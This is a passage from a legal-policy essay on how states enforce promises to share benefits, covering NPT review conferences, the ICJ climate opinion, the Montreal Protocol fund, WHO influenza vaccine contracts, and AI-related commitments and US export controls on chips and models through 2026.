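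Withdrawal is legally the easiest of the three options for a dissatisfied state, but it may also harm that state the most. A non-nuclear state relies on the NPT mainly to keep its neighbours from building nuclear weapons. If Malaysia left, Indonesia would wonder why and might prepare to leave as well. Both would then be less safe, while the five nuclear-weapon states would still have their arsenals. Malaysia could also lose access to nuclear fuel and technology, since suppliers generally require inspections.

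Non-nuclear states once had a way to put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states without breaking or leaving the treaty. The NPT was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years, after which a majority of its parties had to decide how long to extend it. At the 1995 conference, the parties agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. They could have chosen a shorter extension and made the next one depend on progress in disarmament. Because the treaty is now permanent, non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it lapse.

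### Complaints at the review conferences

At a review conference, any party to the NPT can accuse a nuclear-weapon state of breaking Article VI without establishing jurisdiction, proving an injury or addressing the absence of third states. But the conference cannot issue binding orders. In practice, the parties adopt its final document by consensus, so an accused government can help write the conclusions about its own conduct and can block them.

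A final document can still help a court interpret the treaty. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states joined a consensus on an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. A court might treat this as evidence of what the parties understood Article VI to require. It would be better evidence than the General Assembly's annual resolutions, which most of the nuclear-weapon states oppose.

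The final document of the 2000 NPT review conference would not be conclusive evidence of what the NPT requires, since a government could say that it had accepted a political goal rather than a legal interpretation. The document also called for preserving the 1972 treaty limiting American and Russian missile defences. The United States left that treaty two years later, and the NPT's other parties could not stop it.

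The last three conferences have not produced even this kind of record. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the immediate reasons:

- In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, the goal that the parties had endorsed in 1995.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.
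- In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on that sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that consensus was impossible. He did not put the document to the delegates, and said that therefore no state had blocked it.

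Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that future conferences should not focus on such issues. This would remove some of the obstacles to agreement, but it would be hard to ask Iran to accept it when another party to the treaty had just bombed the country. It would also be hard to ask this of the Arab states, which accepted the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 partly because of the promise about the Middle East.

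None of the three conferences failed mainly because of Article VI, but the failures still helped the nuclear-weapon states on disarmament. When a conference ends without a final document, its draft passages on disarmament are not adopted. A government accused of neglecting disarmament can therefore escape criticism without objecting to it, as long as some state rejects another part of the text.

A failed conference leaves the NPT in force and the parties' obligations unchanged, but Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In *Out of the Ashes* (2026), the Arms Control Association considers the review process the best mechanism for dealing with problems such as nuclear buildups, but warns that it is becoming irrelevant. In November 2026, Khotcholava found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months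 on*, 2026).

The states that accused Iran in New York could also pursue their complaint through the IAEA. Its board had already found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and by October 2026 the agency had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association. No inspectorate checks whether the nuclear-weapon states are negotiating in good faith, and no board can report them to the Council, where each has a veto.

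## Promises to share technology and money in climate and health agreements

Three major weapons treaties contain a benefit-sharing pledge in nearly the same words. Article IV of the NPT, Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention all commit the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI also forbids restrictions on the chemical trade that are incompatible with the convention, and requires each party to review its existing rules. No court has enforced any of these clauses. The NPT has no clause referring disputes to a court or tribunal, complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the Security Council, and disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go to the ICJ only if both sides agree. Even in court, a claimant would struggle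 to show how much exchange was "possible", because a supplier can usually say it withheld a centrifuge or a fermenter to stop weapons from spreading.

Governments have made similar promises about climate change, the ozone layer and influenza. In 2025 the International Court of Justice set out the legal duties behind the climate promises. The ozone treaty lets poorer states hold back on their own commitments if the promised help does not arrive. The influenza scheme relies on contracts with vaccine manufacturers.

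### What the climate opinion asks of rich states

The UN climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 require developed countries to help developing ones pay for cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they cause significant harm. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the request, and 132 states co-sponsored it (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. Like the 1996 opinion, this one does not bind states, but this time the Assembly had asked about the treaties in question, and the Court explained at length how it read them.

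In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court held that developed states have a binding duty to provide money. It relied mainly on the verb in Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, under which these states "shall provide financial resources" to developing countries. The Court read this as restating a duty in the 1992 convention, which lists the states that must pay.

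The Paris Agreement does not specify how much developed states must pay. The Court tried to fill this gap by looking to the treaty's purpose, and concluded that these states must pay enough for the parties to achieve their objectives, including the temperature goal. A judge could assess that amount from what the donors can afford and what the recipients need.

This is a loose standard. If Canada halved its climate finance in a year when its economy grew, a judge might well find a breach, but could not easily say how much Canada owed, because the temperature goal depends on every donor and the treaty does not set each donor's share. A reporting duty is much easier to enforce. Developed parties must regularly publish information on the finance they expect to provide, and a court can check whether Canada has done so.

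The promises about technology are weaker. Article 10 obliges the parties to "strengthen cooperative action" on developing and transferring technology. The Court added that states may choose how they co-operate, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence. A developing country could hardly use this to demand the design of a particular battery, which a company, rather than a government, probably owns.

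The Court classed the duty to co-operate as an obligation of conduct, which a state performs by exercising due diligence. A state fails to do so if it does not use all the means at its disposal. What it must do depends on its wealth, current scientific knowledge, and the cost of the available technology. It also depends on international standards, including some decisions of the annual climate conferences. More is required of a country as it develops, and limited means do not excuse undue delay.

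The due diligence standard gives a judge more to assess than good faith alone. Ford complained that assessing a government's seriousness under Article VI is inevitably subjective. In the climate opinion, the Court wrote that judges should apply the due diligence standard objectively. Most of the factors it listed leave a public record in laws, budgets and inspection reports.

The conference decisions may be especially useful to a claimant. In 2024 the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. Because the target is collective, a single donor does not breach it by paying too little. But according to the United Nations text, the Court held that good-faith co-operation includes taking such decisions into account, so a donor that ignored the goal entirely would have a weak defence.

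Customary law also requires states to co-operate, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. The Court said that states need not conclude treaties to meet this duty, but must make good-faith efforts to arrive at "appropriate forms" of collective action. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's 1996 reading of Article VI, and is close to Ford's reading of that article.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, which makes the customary duty more important. According to the Court, a state outside the climate treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that it meets its customary duties. The Court did not say that those duties include payments like the ones in Article 9. It wrote that co-operation requires "more than the transfer of finance or technology". This may imply that some transfer is required,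 but a claimant would have little basis for demanding a specific sum.

### Who may complain about missing money

In its climate opinion, the Court took a broad view of standing, holding that states' duties to protect the climate under the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement are owed to all parties. In the next paragraph, however, it mentioned only the "main mitigation obligations", meaning the duties to limit emissions. Ireland could therefore complain that Canada's emissions plan is too weak, but it is less clear that it could complain that Canada has underpaid Bangladesh.

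Ireland would have a reasonable argument. The Court's general statement did not exclude finance, and the Paris Agreement recognises that more support will allow developing countries to make deeper emissions cuts. Bangladesh would be the more natural claimant, but it would have its own difficulty because the treaty does not promise any country a particular sum.

Ireland and Bangladesh could also ask for different remedies. As an uninjured state, Ireland could ask the Court to order Canada to stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate any injured states. It could not ask for money for itself. Bangladesh could claim compensation, but only by showing a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. If it claimed that the missing money would have paid for a sea wall, it would have to show that the money would have reached Bangladesh and that the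 government would have built the wall.

The opinion helps claimants when other responsible states are absent from the case. The Court said that a state may invoke one wrongdoer's responsibility without invoking everyone else's, in reply to several governments that argued too many states cause climate change for any one of them to be held responsible. Tomka's objection to judging India without China would be weaker here, because scientists can calculate each country's share of emissions and each donor decides what it pays.

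The main obstacle is still finding a court or tribunal with jurisdiction. The ICJ called Article 14 of the climate convention a compromissory clause, but a party accepts the ICJ or arbitration in advance only by making a separate declaration, and very few have. The others can be taken only to conciliation, which ends in a recommendation. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". A claimant against most donors would therefore have to use the optional clause of the ICJ Statute, subject to the exceptions governments have written into their declarations under that clause.

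### Objections and the vote of May 2026

Some high-emitting countries argued before the International Court of Justice that the climate treaties take precedence over other international law on climate change. *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), from IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, describes the Court's rejection of this argument as crucial. If the argument had succeeded, a state that broke its promises might have faced only the compliance committee. The Court held that the ordinary rules on state responsibility apply, including the duty to repair damage.

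Other participants argued that each government could set whatever climate targets it liked, or that nobody could prove which state caused which harm. The Court rejected the first argument because the treaty requires ambitious targets. On the second, it agreed that a claimant must prove causation in each case but did not accept that this was impossible.

The dispute then moved to the General Assembly, where Vanuatu introduced a draft resolution in February 2026. The Pacific Islands News Association reported this under the headline *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). According to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), the United States ran a pressure campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the draft. Firmin's opinion piece *UN Climate Resolution* (2026) also describes a concerted effort by the Trump administration to block it.

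The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) names the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Le Moli reports that the resolution describes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and calls on all states to comply.

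That is far fewer opponents than the 22 states that voted against the first follow-up to the 1996 opinion, but this smaller group included some of the largest emitters and oil producers. Internazionale expected no immediate practical effect. The American position on sharing technology and money has also hardened. In July 2026 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against a UN declaration on cities. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate rejected its wording on concessional finance and technology transfer, among other passages. Having rejected that wording in a political declaration, the United States is unlikely to accept a court's view of how much it owes.

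National courts have begun to use the opinion, and one cited it in finding that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. That case was about what a government owes its own residents, so it offers little help to a state seeking money from another. The resolution is expected to become a reference point for future lawsuits, according to the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action*. No state appears to have sued another over unpaid climate finance. In November 2026 Vanuatu was still arguing that the opinion "must guide" that month's UN climate conference, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026).

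### Making performance depend on help

Under Article 4(7) of the climate convention, the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the promised finance and technology. If the money does not come, a poorer state may do less without needing a court ruling.

This resembles the *exceptio* that Greece invoked against North Macedonia, except that here the parties have written the principle into their treaty, so it does not matter whether general international law recognises it. The poorer state also does not have to find a court, prove its standing or show that the breach was material. But it gets no ruling or money, and can only withhold something that the other side wants.

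The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 originally gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main substances per person each year. China and India stayed out, and they could have offset much of the treaty's benefit by building modern refrigerator industries that used CFCs.

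In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, such as replacing the equipment in a refrigerator factory. They also amended Article 5 to state that these countries' capacity to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The amended article sets out what happens if the help falls short:

1. A developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot meet a limit, because of inadequate help, notifies the treaty's secretariat in writing.
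2. The secretariat passes the notice to the other parties.
3. The parties discuss it at their next meeting and decide what to do.
4. Until they decide, nobody may use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country over the limit.

The procedure protects a poorer state temporarily but does not let it judge its own case permanently. It is hard to find a country that has used it, probably because the donors kept paying. The fund began with $240 million for 1991 to 1993. Donors pledged less than $5 billion in new money over its first three decades, and the parties agreed on a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

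The fund also made its payments depend on performance. In 1999 its executive committee, on which donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats, agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down their CFC production over about a decade. It released the money in yearly instalments, after the World Bank had verified that each country's output was within the agreed limit. China stopped production, except for small amounts for medical inhalers, in July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. Under this arrangement, each side could respond to a breach without a lawsuit and with little loss to itself, donors by withholding the next instalment and recipients by withholding the next production cut.

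Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to end CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with narrow exceptions. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2023 that the parties had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

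The conditional clause explains only part of the treaty's success. Countries had another reason to join because the treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. Few companies made CFCs, and they developed substitutes fairly quickly. The system did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and a later study traced around half of the increase to eastern China.

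Article 4(7) of the climate convention has worked much less well, although its wording is similar. One reason is that developing countries had little to withhold. In 1992 they accepted general duties to report their emissions and adopt climate programmes, whereas the ozone treaty gave them dated limits. As the Court noted, the parties to the ozone treaty must phase out the main substances "according to a fixed schedule", so donors knew which reductions they were funding.

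The climate convention also has no equivalent of the notice procedure, and no fund that commits to covering all of a developing country's agreed extra costs of cutting emissions. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but by the OECD's figures they first reached that level in 2022. That annual target was more than twenty times what donors had pledged to the ozone fund over three decades, which partly explains why they were slower to pay.

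Developing countries have responded by dividing their Paris targets into cuts they will make anyway and deeper ones that depend on support. This is a reasonable use of reciprocity, but a weak threat for most of them. If Bangladesh emits more because the money did not arrive, the donors will hardly notice, and Bangladesh will still suffer from the warming. China and India had more influence over the ozone talks because their actions could undo everyone else's work.

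### Contracts with vaccine makers

The influenza scheme began after Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization in 2007. The WHO's laboratory network passes virus samples to vaccine makers, and Indonesia objected that foreign companies were using its samples to develop vaccines it could not afford. Indonesia had leverage because companies may make the wrong vaccine without samples from the countries where new strains appear.

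The WHO's assembly adopted the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* on 24 May 2011, after four years of negotiations. The framework is not a treaty. Countries are expected to share samples quickly, and companies that receive them from the WHO's network sign a binding contract in return.

The contract template, WHO's *SMTA 2*, obliges a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list:

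- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine production to the WHO;
- reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO to buy at affordable prices;
- donate a set number of courses of antiviral drugs;
- reserve a set number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- grant such licences free of royalties.

A footnote allows the WHO to negotiate vaccine shares of 5 to 20 per cent. The shares apply to "real time" production, so a company must deliver some of each batch as it is made and cannot serve its richest customers first. Vaccine makers have generally agreed to a mix of donated and reserved doses, according to a briefing by Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a group that campaigns for access to medicines.

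Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic tests, have a lighter duty, and universities need only consider contributing. The WHO lists two agreements with large diagnostics manufacturers and 76 with academic and research institutions in its *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. Of those institutions, 29 volunteered a contribution, mostly training.

If the WHO and a company cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or other non-binding means, the template requires binding arbitration. This avoids most of the obstacles that defeated the Marshall Islands. The company consents to arbitration when it signs and cannot withdraw that consent once a dispute arises. Under a 1958 convention, courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an arbitral award against a company's assets, and nobody can veto enforcement.

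The clause has weaknesses, however. Arbitration is to take place "on conditions that are mutually agreed", so a company could delay it by arguing about the rules or the arbitrators, unless its signed contract already settles them. Only the WHO can bring a claim; a country that shared the virus and then received no vaccine is not a party to the contract. Even a quick arbitration takes months, by which time the worst of a pandemic may be over, and an award of money would not give people the doses they needed earlier.

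The company's own government, which has not signed the contract, may also prevent delivery by banning exports or buying the whole supply. In 2009 an Australian manufacturer had to meet its own government's needs before exporting swine flu vaccine to the United States. In 2021 India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccines during a severe wave of infections, which left poorer countries short of doses they were counting on.

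Nobody knows how well the contracts would work, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. They did not apply to COVID-19, which is not influenza. The WHO has estimated that they would give it more than 400 million vaccine doses. In the 2009 pandemic it relied on voluntary donations and distributed 78 million doses to 77 countries, many of them late. The framework has already brought in money, however. Companies that use the laboratory network are asked to contribute a total of $28 million a year, most of which pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and other preparations.

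### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

In May 2025 the WHO's assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement that extends this model beyond influenza. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, with at least 10 per cent donated. In a 2023 draft, the 20 per cent share was only one of several options.

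The agreement leaves the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS), and states cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. The annex is supposed to put access to samples and the sharing of benefits "on equal footing" (WHO, 2026). Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing it (WHO, 2026). The assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session before then, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas.

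In June the WHO and Brazil appealed to the leaders of the world's major economies to finish the annex (WHO, *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026). Another round of talks in September ended without consensus. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) found the delegates calm and moving closer to agreement, but still discussing which pathogens to cover, whether to leave influenza out, and which laboratories and genetic databases could take part. After the November round, member states repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

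Governments disagree mainly about what companies must give in return for samples and data. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes high-income countries as focused on protecting pharmaceutical innovation and keeping genetic data open to companies. Developing countries worry that if anyone can download a virus's genetic sequence, a company could make the vaccine without signing a contract.

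Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks this worry is justified and that the scheme uses the wrong kind of leverage. Companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, and it may be impossible to prove which sample they used. Restricting access could also slow the research that vaccines depend on. He would instead have governments impose the sharing duty when they authorise a product or allow its sale, since every manufacturer needs permission to sell.

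This would solve the problem of tracing samples, but it gives most of the power to the governments with the largest markets. Few large companies could refuse if the European Union made sharing a condition of selling vaccines in Europe, but if Malawi did the same, a company might not sell there. The governments with the most leverage often host the manufacturers and want the first doses for their own people. The United States, which has several of the largest manufacturers, left the WHO in January 2026, so an annex without another source of leverage may fail to cover much of the world's production.

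### Precision, forum and remedy

| | Climate finance after the 2025 opinion | Ozone treaty, Article 5 | Influenza contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A binding duty, with no amount and no share for each donor | Dated limits for poorer states and a fund with a fixed three-year budget | Usually at least 10 per cent of production for each vaccine supply option |
| Forum | The ICJ or arbitration if both states have consented, otherwise conciliation | A meeting of the parties | Arbitration between the WHO and the company |
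| Remedy | An order to perform, and compensation if the claimant proves causation | The poorer state may delay while the parties decide what to do | A binding award against the company |
| Results | No known judgment between states over finance | Nearly 99 per cent of banned substances phased out | No pandemic, so no doses owed yet |

The influenza contracts are at least as exact as the ozone treaty, so precision alone does not explain why the treaty did best. Its parties also dealt with each other repeatedly. A donor that missed a payment in 1995 would have seen the effect on developing countries' cooperation within a few years, and could still have made up the shortfall. An influenza pandemic may come once in a generation, so a company that breaks its contract during one has much less reason to fear what the WHO will do next time.

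A court or arbitrator is therefore most useful when a promise falls due only once, but in such cases a ruling often comes too late. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring part of the benefit in advance, as the influenza scheme does with its yearly payments. They could also have the company's host government promise not to block exports, so that both are bound. The same difficulty would arise with access to AI models or computing power, which companies mostly own and governments can restrict.

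## What AI-leading states have promised other states so far

An AI-leading state is one where the most capable AI models, or the computing power to train them, are concentrated. The United States and China are the clearest examples. Both have promised other countries that they will cooperate on AI and spread its benefits, but nearly all of these promises are political and not legally binding. In a dispute over access to AI, another state could most plausibly invoke binding duties in older trade agreements, which governments wrote with other goods and services in mind.

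### A treaty with no court

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States and Britain signed that day. Signing alone does not oblige them to carry out the treaty, which they must also ratify. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* records.

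The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires parties to keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can choose to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice, but it may amend that declaration at any time.

The convention's exceptions cover much of what worries other governments. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's most capable model may therefore be largely exempt for months before its release.

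Under the convention, parties "shall co-operate" in achieving its purpose and exchange useful information "as appropriate", but they are only encouraged to help other states follow its terms. It contains no real pledge to share benefits, and a country that lacks chips could not use this wording to demand them.

In a dispute, the parties must seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include a conference of the parties. The conference can make recommendations. Norway could take Britain to the ICJ over an alleged breach only on some other basis for jurisdiction, such as their optional clause declarations. A party can leave about three months after giving notice, without the explanation that the NPT requires.

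China did not take part in drafting the convention. It could join only once the convention is in force and every party has agreed to invite it.

### Declarations at the United Nations and the summits

The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, comes closer to a promise of access. In it, governments encouraged partnerships to give developing countries more training, open AI models and computing power, and asked the UN Secretary-General to propose options for a voluntary fund. The compact is annexed to an Assembly resolution, so it is only a recommendation, like the resolutions that Bolivia cited unsuccessfully against Chile. It also does not specify an amount or a supplier.

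The compact also led to two new UN bodies, which the Assembly set up in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists that assesses the effects of AI but may not prescribe policy or study military uses. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments and others. Neither body can rule on a complaint. The United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

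Governments have made further promises at AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, resolved to cooperate on AI safety. China endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to. All three endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which describes a charter on wider access to AI resources as voluntary and non-binding. At the same summit, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A judge would find evidence here that the United States intended not to be bound.

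China has publicly been more favorable to sharing. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on building AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. But these texts mostly express an attitude, as Chile's statements to Bolivia did. If Laos asked for a thousand processors and China refused, it would be hard to identify a promise that China had broken. Even if the texts contained a clear promise, Laos could not sue under the optional clause.

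The two governments have also made promises to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen that November, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

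An oral promise by a president can bind a state, as the French nuclear tests cases show. But here the public account came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a television interview, and a court would need to know what the two leaders actually said. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that an officer switched the system on. The NPT's parties left such questions open at their 2026 review conference, which failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

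| Instrument | Main promise | Owed to | Legally binding? | Where complaints go | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI consistent with human rights; cooperate | Other parties | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Negotiation or the conference of the parties | About three months after notice |
| Global Digital Compact | Encourage wider access to AI skills, models and computing power | UN members generally | No | UN review meetings | No procedure needed |
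| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Scientific assessments and discussion | UN members generally | No duties on AI policy | Nowhere | By not taking part |
| Summit declarations | Cooperation on safety and, later, access | Other endorsers | No | The next summit, informally | No procedure needed |
| China's initiatives | Training, infrastructure and equal rights to develop AI | Mainly developing countries | No | Nowhere | A change of policy |
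| Trump–Xi understandings | A safety channel; human involvement in military decisions | Each other | Doubtful | Direct talks | No known procedure |
| US–UK technology deal | Cooperation on AI and other technologies | Each other | No | Direct talks | A change of policy |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Tariff terms; cooperation on export controls | Each other | Yes, once in force | Consultations | Termination by either side |

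### Agreements about chips

Governments that want American chips have usually negotiated with Washington one at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but the chips still needed export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to the Emirati company G42. The partnership gave the Emirates a better chance of obtaining licences but no known legal right to them.

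Britain's technology agreement with the United States, signed in September 2025, is a memorandum that creates no legal obligations. The United States suspended it within three months over trade disagreements, and Britain's only recourse was to negotiate.

The reciprocal trade agreement that Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025 differs in form. Each government "shall" apply agreed tariff rates, according to the text reproduced by the American Presidency Project. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia can terminate reciprocal trade agreement with US at any time*. They must consult in good faith before either acts against the other.

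The bargain between the United States and Malaysia is lopsided on exports. In a joint statement, Malaysia promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. On technology, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a summary by the US trade representative, lists cooperation on export controls. That would oblige Malaysia to help enforce American limits on chips, which is very different from giving it a right to buy them.

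The nearest thing to a general benefit-sharing pledge was the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have controlled worldwide exports of advanced chips and some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with 18 allies and partners exempt from many of the limits. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, places willing to accept safety and security measures would receive access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips. The rule offered access in return for restraint, much as Article IV of the NPT does.

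But the promise was in domestic law, which one government can change alone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. In between, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China through another regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An ally that had planned a data centre around the 2025 exemption would have had no treaty right to it.

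### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the American company Anthropic from providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in American use of export controls.

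On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and global access resumed on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). The letter was addressed to Anthropic and contained no commitment to foreign governments about future export controls.

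General international law would not have helped any of those governments show that it was owed a duty. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the ICJ held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. Losing access to Fable might have harmed a French hospital, but France would still have needed a promise to rely on.

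None of the AI declarations supplied one. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has binding rules, but its main agreement on trade in goods is a poor fit for a model running on a company's servers. Its agreement on services mostly governs how a country treats foreign suppliers, whereas this order restricted an American supplier. France also could not easily complain that the United States had favoured another foreign country, because the order applied to all foreign nationals.

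There was a better argument for foreigners inside the United States. Under a 1953 treaty of friendship and commerce, Japanese nationals and companies may generally do business there on the same terms as Americans, and disputes can go to the ICJ. Japan could have argued that an order denying a Japanese businesswoman in California a tool available to her American competitors broke this promise. It would have met two problems:

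- Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans too, so she was no worse off than her competitors, although the order itself discriminated.
- The treaty allows measures necessary to protect essential security interests. In 1986 the Court held that it could review a similar exception in an American treaty with Nicaragua, so the United States could not simply declare the matter closed. It might still have won on the facts, given how capable the models were.

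A court would also have been too slow. Iran waited eleven weeks in 2018 for an interim order against American sanctions, while Anthropic's models were back in under three weeks. A government that wants protection against another shutdown may do better with a model whose weights it can download, since nobody else can switch off a copy on its own computers. The government would still need chips to run the model, and later versions might not be available.

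### The November rule on remote access

The second event concerned chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November, just as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi, BIS released a rule against this (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) said that companies must not get around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

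Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two main licence requirements. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the final customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

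"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. Article VI lacks this kind of precise standard, but the standard only limits other countries' access and does not entitle them to any amount below the limit.

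The rule also affects chips that have already left the United States. If a Malaysian operator begins using them for a large Chinese customer, it may need an American licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026) had published guidance in May telling bona fide operators that they did not have to stop certain ongoing activities. Operators who relied on that guidance had six months before the terms changed.

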